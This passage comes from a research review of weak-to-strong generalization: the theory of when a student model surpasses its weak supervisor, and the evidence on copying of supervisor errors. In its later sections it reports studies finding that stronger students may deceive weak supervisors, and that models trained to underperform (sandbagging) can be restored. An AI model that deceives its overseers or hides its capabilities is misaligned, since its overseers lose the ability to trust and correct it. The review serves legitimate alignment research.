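Refinement and ILR both rely on answers written by the strong model, but such answers do not always help. In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on eight datasets at once, covering skills such as mathematics, planning and fact-checking. Each model supervised the next larger one. On average, students beat their supervisors by about as much as when they learned each skill separately. Worse labels for one skill did little harm to the others.

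The researchers then had the trained student relabel its training data and trained a second student on the new labels. The second student did worse than the first. Mixing the two sets of labels worked better than using only the student's labels, but not as well as using only the original weak labels. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, saying that a student trained on its own answers becomes more certain of them whether or not they are right.

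Comparing the studies suggests when a strong model's answers are useful:

| Who writes the new answers | Who selects them | Effect on the next student |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained strong model with weak examples in its prompt (Somerstep and colleagues) | No one | Avoids most of the damage from weak answers |
| Student trained on the weak answers to the same questions (Zhou and colleagues) | No one | Worse than the first student |
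| Student trained on weak answers to other questions (Ye and colleagues) | No one | Worse |
| Student trained on weak answers to other questions (Ye and colleagues) | Weak supervisor | Better |

A student already trained on weak answers has absorbed some of their errors and may put them back into the data. Using a model that hasn't been trained on them avoids this problem, provided that it can already do the task. Having the student answer only new questions did not prevent the decline, but adding a check did, even an unreliable one. The tasks and models differ too much for this to be a firm rule.

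*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* used a two-stage method, and selection also contributed to its gains on school mathematics. Filtering out answers that are probably wrong tends to leave mostly easy questions, so the method improves both the answers and the selection of questions.

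## What theory predicts about when the student surpasses its supervisor

On written answers, some students improved on their supervisors and others learned their supervisors' mistakes. Several groups have tried to work out mathematically when each should happen. Their predictions seem to conflict, largely because the groups assume different things about how easily a student can reproduce its supervisor's errors.

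### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where a model predicts a number, such as an essay's score. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predictions and the correct numbers. The misfit is the same measure applied to the student's and the supervisor's predictions. Their main result is:

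student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit after training is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

A small example shows why a student's disagreement with its supervisor can be a good sign. Suppose two essays both deserve a 3, but the supervisor gives one a 2 and the other a 5. The student's internal representation doesn't distinguish the essays, so it has to give them the same score, and 3.5 fits the supervisor's labels best. The supervisor's mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5, and the misfit, the mean squared gap between the student's scores and the supervisor's, is 1.5², or 2.25. The student's error is 0.25, which is the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The student does better because it can't learn the supervisor's distinction between the essays, which was entirely error.

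The general proof treats each possible set of predictions as a point, with the squared distance between two points defined as their average squared difference. The functions the student can learn form a region that contains the truth, while the supervisor is usually outside it. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the supervisor.

The supervisor, the student and the truth form a triangle. The angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student would not be at the closest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality. If the student can learn every linear function of its representation, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the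 misfit.

### How the premises fare in real finetuning

The region must be convex for the small step toward the truth to stay inside it. This means that the student can also learn any weighted average of two functions it can learn. That is true if researchers freeze the strong model and train only a linear layer on top, since an average of linear functions is linear. It is usually not true of ordinary finetuning, which also changes the representations, because a single network usually can't compute the average of the outputs of two networks of its size.

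In simulations, Charikar and colleagues added a nonlinear function after the linear layer, which breaks convexity, and the gain still matched the misfit. This is a much milder change than finetuning a whole language model. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification with cross-entropy. It relaxed the convexity premise by combining several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows. Xu and colleagues dropped the premise. In their analysis, the student is more likely to surpass its supervisor if it approximates the supervisor's posterior mean, a kind of average, and a larger student can approximate it better.

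The second premise, that the region contains the truth, amounts to assuming a perfect strong ceiling. Real ceilings have some error, which weakens the guarantee by a term proportional to the square root of that error. If the ceiling error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so even before any constant factor the term could cancel the 0.08 gain in the first example.

The student also needs enough weak labels to find the closest point. A limited number weakens the guarantee by adding another error term, and halving that term takes 16 times as many labels.

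Even when all the premises hold, the inequality may not guarantee that the student improves on its supervisor. A student flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor exactly has a misfit of zero, and a large model can come close to that when all its weights are trained.

### Tests of the misfit result

In simulations with small networks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When they swapped the roles, so that the network with the better representation supervised the other, the misfit instead matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. A large misfit between student and supervisor therefore indicates a gain only if the student has the better representation. The larger network does not always have it. When pretraining data were scarce, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one.

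The researchers also predicted properties of molecules, using eight small transformers to supervise a larger one. The student's error should be no greater than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The table shows two supervisors for each dataset, with results averaged over three data splits.

| Property | Supervisor's width | Predicted limit | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility in fat (Lipop) | 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
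| Solubility in fat (Lipop) | 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | 96 | −0.89 | 1.39 |
| Solubility in water (ESOL) | 8 | 0.26 | 3.42 |
| Energy of dissolving in water (FreeSolv) | 32 | −0.16 | 5.00 |
| Energy of dissolving in water (FreeSolv) | 64 | 2.91 | 3.84 |

The student's average error was above the limit in all 24 combinations of supervisor and dataset. Some limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error, so the extra error terms must have been large. The limit was still useful for choosing a supervisor, because the supervisor with the lowest limit produced the best student on two of the three datasets. But calculating the limit requires correct labels, because it includes the supervisor's error.

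Tests on essay scores and French reviews showed a similar relation between misfit and gain. All the tests on real data froze the strong model and trained only a linear layer, so they provide little evidence about ordinary finetuning.

### Similar examples and the cost of copying mistakes

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains gains in classification by the similarity between examples. It distinguishes pseudolabel correction, where the student gets examples right that the supervisor labelled wrongly, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

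Suppose the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". The rule wrongly labels "an incredible waste of time" positive but correctly labels "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without getting the second phrase wrong. If most of the labelled paraphrases are correct, the student fits the labels best by correcting the mistake. It will also tend to get "a complete waste of time" right, which the rule doesn't label.

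This depends on two conditions. The student has to be robust, meaning that it usually gives similar examples the same label. The data also need what Lang and colleagues call expansion, which means that wrongly labelled or unlabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbors. For a fully robust student, they proved a limit that applies separately to each class:

student's error ≤ disagreement with weak labels + supervisor's error × (1 − 1.5c)

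Here c measures the expansion between correctly and wrongly labelled examples. If the supervisor's error and its disagreement with the student are both 0.20 and c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 0.13. If c is 0, the limit is 0.40, which does not guarantee any improvement. More disagreement raises this limit, because a classifier can depart from correct labels as well as wrong ones, but it lowers the limit in the misfit result.

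Lang and colleagues tested the theory with this kind of rule on IMDb film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on a pretrained model's representations. The predicted limits come from a tighter version of the formula, and the student's errors are the worst of five runs.

| True sentiment | Expansion (c) | Rule's error | Predicted limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
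| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but not on positive ones, consistent with the limits. On reviews the rule had left unlabelled, its error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This test used only one dataset, and the researchers estimated c with a rough search because calculating it exactly is impractical. Coverage expansion matters less for the 2023 experiment, where the supervisor labelled every example, than for methods that discard uncertain labels.

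In this account, whether the student surpasses its supervisor depends on the student's representation. A student that only counts words could learn the supervisor's rule, fit every weak label, and do no better than the supervisor.

### A model in which training passes on the errors

Somerstep and colleagues found that their students picked up factual errors along with a pirate's style, and they developed a theory that predicts this result from ordinary finetuning. They treat the strong model as a mixture of concepts, such as personas, and the aim is to make it use just one of them. The weak model uses the right concept but carries it out badly, for example by talking like a pirate but getting the facts wrong.

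Finetuning pulls the student toward the weak labels, while limits on training hold it near its original behavior. Neither is correct, so a compromise between them isn't either. With η as the strength of the hold, the student's error is at least

(1/(1 + η))² × supervisor's error + (η/(1 + η))² × original model's error

plus another term that is never negative. With no hold (η = 0), the student inherits the supervisor's full error. Suppose that error is 0.20 and the original model's error is 0.50. With η at 1, the student's error is at least 0.05 + 0.125, or 0.175. It might do slightly better than its supervisor, but no number of weak labels would bring its error to zero. This applies to systematic errors. Random ones would average out with enough labels.

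Refinement, in which the strong model writes new answers after seeing a few of the weak model's answers, avoids much of the problem because the weak answers only influence which concept the strong model uses. But Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that some error remains, because flawed examples leave the model unsure which concept they illustrate. If the model gives the pirate persona a weight of 80%, a fifth of the new training answers will come from other personas.

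They also proved that a better method exists in principle. It separates the concepts in both models' answers, matches them, and uses the strong model's own version of the concept found in the weak model's answers. Its error approaches zero as the amount of data grows, provided the concepts are distinct enough to match. A simple version based on clustering taught GPT-4o-mini a persona without reducing its accuracy. The researchers consider the method idealized and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

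### Why the predictions differ

The transfer-learning model is compatible with the misfit result. Its supervisor and student compute the same kind of function, so the student can copy the supervisor's systematic errors exactly. The misfit is then zero, and the misfit inequality doesn't guarantee a gain either. In Charikar and colleagues' analysis, the student outperforms the supervisor when its representation cannot express some of the supervisor's errors, and in Lang and colleagues' analysis, it does so when copying the errors would mean getting similar examples wrong.

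Real tasks probably fall on both sides. A language model can easily learn to state false facts when it talks like a pirate, since the style doesn't conflict with them. Learning that "an incredible waste of time" is praise is harder when the model already groups that phrase with complaints.

However, a large student can often represent its supervisor's errors and still outperform it. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) shows how this can happen in a simple model of classification. The student can imitate the supervisor perfectly, and it fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. But it has many more features than labels, and training finds the solution with the smallest weights. The errors then spread thinly over many features that barely affect new predictions, while the correct signal builds up in a few prominent ones.

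### Two phases set by the number of weak labels

The supervisor in this model trains on n correct labels and is barely better than guessing. The student trains on a larger number of weak labels, nᵘ. If u is above a certain threshold, the student's accuracy approaches 100% as the problem grows, but below it the student also ends up guessing. If the threshold were 1.2, for example, a supervisor trained on 1,000 correct labels would have to provide roughly 4,000 weak ones. The threshold depends on how prominent the correct signal is in each model's features.

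In Wu and Sahai's simulations with 50 correct labels, accuracy rose gradually as they added weak labels. They point out that the sharp change occurs only in the limit of very large problems. It also requires the truth to line up with one of the most prominent directions in the student's features. Otherwise, they expect accuracy to move from one intermediate level to another.

Fewer weak labels can sometimes be better. Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features, although they did not prove this. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a related idea for a supervisor and student that can learn exactly the same linear functions. A limited number of weak labels confines the student to a small part of the space of possible solutions, so it cannot reproduce the supervisor exactly.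 This can happen even when the student's representation is no better than the supervisor's.

### Training for too long

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived limits on how far a student's performance can move from its supervisor's. Measuring both error and disagreement by KL divergence, they proved that

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C × √disagreement

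where C is a constant. If further training cuts the disagreement to a quarter, the largest possible gain is half as big. So is the largest possible loss, because the formula does not show which of the two models is better. To guarantee a gain, the researchers needed reverse KL and the same convexity premise as Charikar and colleagues.

A similar result covers calibration, how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. For yes-or-no questions, the student's calibration error can differ from the supervisor's by at most √(1 − e^(−disagreement)). This limit is loose, since even a disagreement of 0.01 allows a difference of 0.10, twice the calibration error of the smallest Pythia supervisor.

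Yao and colleagues tested longer training on harmlessness preferences. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model supervised three larger ones, and the smallest GPT-2 supervised three larger GPT-2 models. With more passes through the data, the students became less accurate but better calibrated, approaching their supervisors on both measures. The largest GPT-2 eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. This result is consistent with the limits but does not follow from them.

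*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) gives a more specific reason to stop training early. In the simplified networks it analyzes, the student first learns the parts of the supervisor's predictions that are relevant to the task. If training stops then, the student has learned little of the rest, which includes many of the supervisor's errors.

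### What pretraining contributes

Most of these theories start with a student that already has useful representations. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes where that advantage comes from. In its model, the correct answer depends on one direction in data with very many dimensions. A randomly initialized student starts almost perpendicular to that direction and makes no real progress, even with correct labels. Pretraining finds the most prominent direction in unlabelled data. If this is close enough to the correct direction, finetuning on weak labels moves the student toward the correct one.

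The supervisor's bias eventually stops that progress. The upper bound on the student's final error includes a term proportional to the square of the bias. For three example functions, the proof requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, but simulations succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. In longer simulations, well-pretrained students quickly overtook the supervisor and then slowly drifted back toward its level.

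The researchers then finetuned 154 snapshots saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, using models with about 1 billion parameters to supervise them on helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. The earliest snapshots did not outperform their supervisors, but later ones did. The snapshots' accuracy rose over the course of pretraining and then leveled off.

This shows that parameter count alone does not make a student strong. It is weaker evidence for the theory, since almost any theory would predict that a barely pretrained model does badly. The study also found that a snapshot's success correlated closely with how well a linear probe could read the relevant concept from its activations, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. But the students were linear classifiers on frozen activations, so a close match is not surprising.

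*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also attributes the gain to features the strong model already has from pretraining, and derives this by analyzing how a two-layer network trains. This addresses a criticism in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) that earlier theories often show a good solution exists without showing that ordinary gradient-based training would find it.

### Patterns in the experiments

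The theories explain why overtraining hurts and why the student's pretraining matters. They agree less on how good the supervisor has to be. Lang and colleagues assume it is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class, and the pretraining theory assumes its bias is limited. Both assumptions fit the chess results, where very weak supervisors taught the student almost nothing. Wu and Sahai's student can learn from labels that are barely better than chance, but only because the labels are plentiful and the errors are scattered. The errors would not be scattered if the supervisor made the same mistake on similar questions.

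The theories leave some of the main findings unexplained, including why students recovered so much less of the gap on ChatGPT preference data than on other language tasks. The reason might be how preference pairs cluster in the student's representation, or how easily the student can copy a rater's mistakes, but these studies did not measure either on that data.

The theories also cannot predict whether a particular student will succeed. If the premises of the misfit result hold exactly, a student's error cannot exceed its supervisor's, yet the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored about 3 points lower in accuracy than its supervisor. The misfit result concerns average loss, not accuracy, but a gap this large suggests that at least one premise failed.

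## Whether students copy their supervisors' errors, and how far the analogy with people holds

In most theories of weak-to-strong generalization, a student's success depends on how easily it can copy its supervisor's errors. The 2023 study measured this copying directly, and later researchers tested supervisors with more systematic errors. Their results are also relevant to whether a small model is a good substitute for a human supervisor.

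### How often students agree with their supervisors

Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of the questions. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with it on exactly those 70%. If they agree on 80%, the student must share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. With naive finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes. This happened in all three task families and at every model size.

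Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This is surprising because a larger model can more easily fit any labels, including wrong ones. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited finetuning data. The confidence loss reduced copying further. In a few cases, the student's answers were correct more often than they matched its supervisor's, which means it had learned the correct concept better than the labels it trained on.

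Copying also explains why students far more capable than their supervisors often lost accuracy late in training. They were learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes. The decline often began during the first pass through the data, before these students had seen any example twice, so ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes particular examples, doesn't explain it.

Large students copied fewer mistakes than small ones but also lost accuracy late in training. These findings are consistent because a large student can lose part of its early advantage and still finish with fewer copied mistakes.

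A student that gives some of its supervisor's wrong answers may still hold more accurate information than those answers show. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes with correct labels on the strong model's activations. On a selection of language tasks, the probes averaged 72% accuracy before the model was finetuned and 78% after it was finetuned on weak labels. Finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Finetuning on weak labels had made the correct concept easier for a linear probe to extract, although training the probe still required correct labels.

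### Errors that are easy to imitate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake the supervisor made while holding its accuracy fixed. They started with linear classifiers for the science questions in SciQ, all using features from the same language model. The supervisor had only some of the features and the student had all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The student improved little on the supervisor and agreed with it far more often than the supervisor was right.

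The researchers then took correct labels and reversed some at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers added random reversals to a real supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the reversals.

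Tests on other language tasks gave similar results. When the wrong labels came from a weak model, students often improved for a while before learning the mistakes. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much faster. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, each question included the supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR was 0.002 with naive finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks.

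*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests why students correct some errors. If a pretrained model already has a strong concept of the intended behavior, that behavior may be the simplest pattern that fits the feedback reasonably well. The result for long questions shows the limits of this explanation, since "wrong when the question is long" is also a simple pattern. Human supervisors may make mistakes that follow simple patterns too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* notes that human annotators sometimes share AI judges' bias toward wordy answers.

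A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved this for students that learn linear functions. In one of their examples, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error.

### Supervisors that rely on a shortcut

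A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and some feature that does not determine it. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, and 5% of the training images break this pattern. A supervisor trained on these images can do well by relying on the background, but it will mislabel many of the exceptions.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) varied the share of such exceptions separately in the supervisor's training data and in the images it labelled for the student. They used four image datasets and pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models, training only a classifier on each model's fixed features.

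Students of a supervisor trained on balanced data gained more as their own data became more balanced. Students of a supervisor trained on the original, unbalanced data still beat their supervisor when their own data were equally unbalanced, but their advantage shrank as the researchers balanced those data by adding exceptions. Since the supervisor and the test stayed the same, the smaller advantage means that balancing the data made the students less accurate. A likely reason is that the supervisor mislabels exceptions more often, so adding them gives students more wrong labels that follow the same pattern.

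In the simplified regression problem that Liu and colleagues analyzed, the student's gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the share of exceptions in the supervisor's data and the share in the student's. If exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 10% of the student's, and they differ enough from the other examples, the student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels.

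The researchers also tested a remedy. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes it less for confidently contradicting a label. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative gains of 4% to 12% on the four datasets. The method doesn't require knowing which images are exceptions. With a biased supervisor, however, it works partly by dropping exceptions from the training set, which removes many of the bad labels without correcting them.

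### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

A supervisor may also be unreliable because the data are new to it. Jeon and colleagues found that naive students gained almost nothing on three such image datasets. The confidence loss raised average PGR only from 0.018 to 0.028, and it lowered the student's accuracy on satellite images. On product reviews by people new to the supervisor, it lowered PGR for all three pairs of models, in one case from 0.11 to 0.005. But on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which were familiar to the supervisor, it raised accuracy from 66.8% to 68.3%. A method that works on familiar data may therefore fail on unfamiliar data, where people most need it.

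Jeon and colleagues' own method learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, and training then alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the highest weight, even though the method had no correct labels. Weighting is useful when some supervisors handle new data better than others, but it cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed only in their random seeds, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge may not capture the diversity of human annotators.

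### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

Students can also make mistakes that their supervisors are unlikely to notice. Osooli and colleagues counted a strong model's error as a blind spot if the strong model scored the correct reply below 0.25 while the weak model scored it between 0.25 and 0.75.

Osooli and colleagues looked for a warning sign of blind-spot errors and found one in the variance of the strong model's scores. Across eight combinations of training procedure and dataset, the rank correlation between this variance and the share of blind-spot errors was 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme case. The definition of a blind-spot error accounts for some of this correlation. In the case with the lowest variance, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so few could fall below 0.25 if they were centered near 0.5. Osooli and colleagues call the finding exploratory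 because it rests on only eight cases.

Variance also left some differences unexplained. Of the two strong models trained with reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF, the one with the lower variance had the larger share of blind-spot errors. The researchers had trained the two models' weak supervisors differently. A student's blind-spot errors therefore seem to depend on both its own confidence and where its supervisor is unsure.

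*Super(ficial)-alignment* tested students with conflicting goals. A weak reward model labelled 4,000 pairs of replies for harmlessness, and one student trained on those labels alone. In one version of the conflict, another student got extra training toward the harmful reply whenever it already favored that reply. In a milder version, the other student also trained on 4,000 pairs about helpfulness. The researchers then counted how many of the harmlessness questions that only the first student answered correctly were "known" to the strong model but not to the weak one. A model counted as knowing an answer if it gave the answer a probability of at least 0.75 after training on correct labels.

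The share of such questions grew with the capability gap between the models. A stronger student knows more, so more questions fall into this category to begin with. But in a check with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the share of new errors in the category grew faster than the category itself. The researchers concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive their supervisors.

A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are uncertain or often wrong on questions it does not know, so they do little to keep the student on the right answer when another goal favors a different one. The student would not need to know what its supervisor knows. This would also explain why training only on the supervisor's correct, confident labels did not help, since the student then had no labels for the questions its supervisor did not know. The researchers acknowledge a similar ambiguity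 in students trained without a second goal, where wrong labels could account for the apparent deception. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Future models may imitate people easily

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman models that could make their results too optimistic. The first, which they called imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human text. A model trained on human labels could then learn to answer as a person would, even when it is capable of a more accurate answer. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting what small models say.

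The evidence on copying makes this concern more serious. Students did well partly because they were bad at reproducing their supervisors' errors, and PGR fell almost to zero when the researchers made imitation trivial by putting the supervisor's answer in the question. A real model would fall somewhere between these cases, since it would have to predict the human answer.

In *Great Models Think Alike*, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate language models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how much more often models from different developers in the same group agreed than their accuracies alone would predict. Students had gained most when their mistakes differed from their supervisors', so this trend could reduce the benefit of having one advanced model supervise another. This trend is only indirect evidence about human supervisors,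 because they compared models of similar ability.

The experiment with hurried human workers showed that a strong student can improve on flawed human answers, but it used everyday requests whose answers people could still judge. Burns and colleagues suggested a harder test, in which third-grade children would supervise the strongest available models.

### Today's models have already read human-level answers

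The second difference is pretraining leakage, where the pretraining text includes human answers to similar tasks. Burns and colleagues thought it highly likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ appeared there in some form. Weak labels may then only need to elicit what the model already learned from that text. A superhuman model might instead learn through reinforcement learning or other training without human examples, and that knowledge could be harder to elicit.

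The image experiment with AlexNet is the best evidence that weak-to-strong generalization does not require leakage, since its students had seen no category labels in pretraining. However, visual categories may be unusually easy to find in a model trained on pictures. A model may not represent as clearly whether a piece of code is safe to run.

Burns and colleagues also listed assumptions behind their wider plan for aligning superhuman models. One was that pretrained models would not have long-term goals and so would not pretend to be aligned. Another was that the first models able to automate alignment research would be only moderately superhuman, so weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of, say, four orders of magnitude in effective compute. If the assumption about goals is wrong, a model might hide what it can do. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026)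 found that weakly supervised training can restore the performance of models trained to underperform, provided the models cannot tell training from deployment.

### A method or a model of the problem

Researchers disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a way to supervise capable models or only a way to study the problem. The dispute involves scalable oversight, which often means helping people judge work they could not assess alone, for instance by having AI models critique it. Some researchers treat the two methods as complementary, with scalable oversight improving the labels and weak-to-strong generalization getting more out of labels that are still flawed. Burns and colleagues took this view when they listed weak-to-strong techniques alongside RLHF and scalable oversight as ways to align a model that could automate alignment research.

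Other researchers treat the experiment as a model of the oversight problem, for testing many kinds of methods. They object that training a model on flawed labels and hoping it generalizes well is not a method. A third view is that "weak-to-strong generalization" describes a phenomenon, and that a technique based on it would have to specify how people provide the labels or demonstrations and how the student uses them.

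The 2023 paper can be read in more than one way, since it also proposes using the setup to compare oversight methods. But the objection is a good one for naive finetuning. A positive PGR shows that a student outperformed its supervisor on some task, but it gives a developer nothing new to do. The confidence loss and iterative label refinement are methods, and the experiment is a way to measure how well they work.

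### Checking the result with better labels

EleutherAI concluded that weak-to-strong generalization is not by itself a complete solution to scalable oversight, because someone has to check students against answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision. The weak labels cannot serve as this check, since a student that copied every mistake in them would get a perfect score.

Burns and colleagues asked whether researchers could estimate a student's errors without any correct labels. An example from Li and Cai shows that this is impossible in general. Suppose u, z and v are coin flips that each equal 1 or −1, and the task is to predict a number that depends on them. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z. The table gives mean squared errors for two possible formulas for the true number.

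| Correct number | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −0.5u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Weak-to-strong training does harm in the first case and helps in the second. The inputs and both models' predictions are identical in the two cases, so distinguishing them takes one correct label, however much unlabelled data is available. Real problems have more than two possible answers and need more labels. Li and Cai showed that the number of correct labels needed to choose among several supervisors depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. Their proofs cover linear students and squared error, so they do not establish how many labels a finetuned language model would need.

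Correct labels for easy questions also don't always help a model with much harder ones. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on the correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and then tested them on harder puzzles. The models often improved on puzzles well above the difficulty they had trained on, up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or higher, they did no better than before finetuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Testing only on moderately hard puzzles would not have revealed this.
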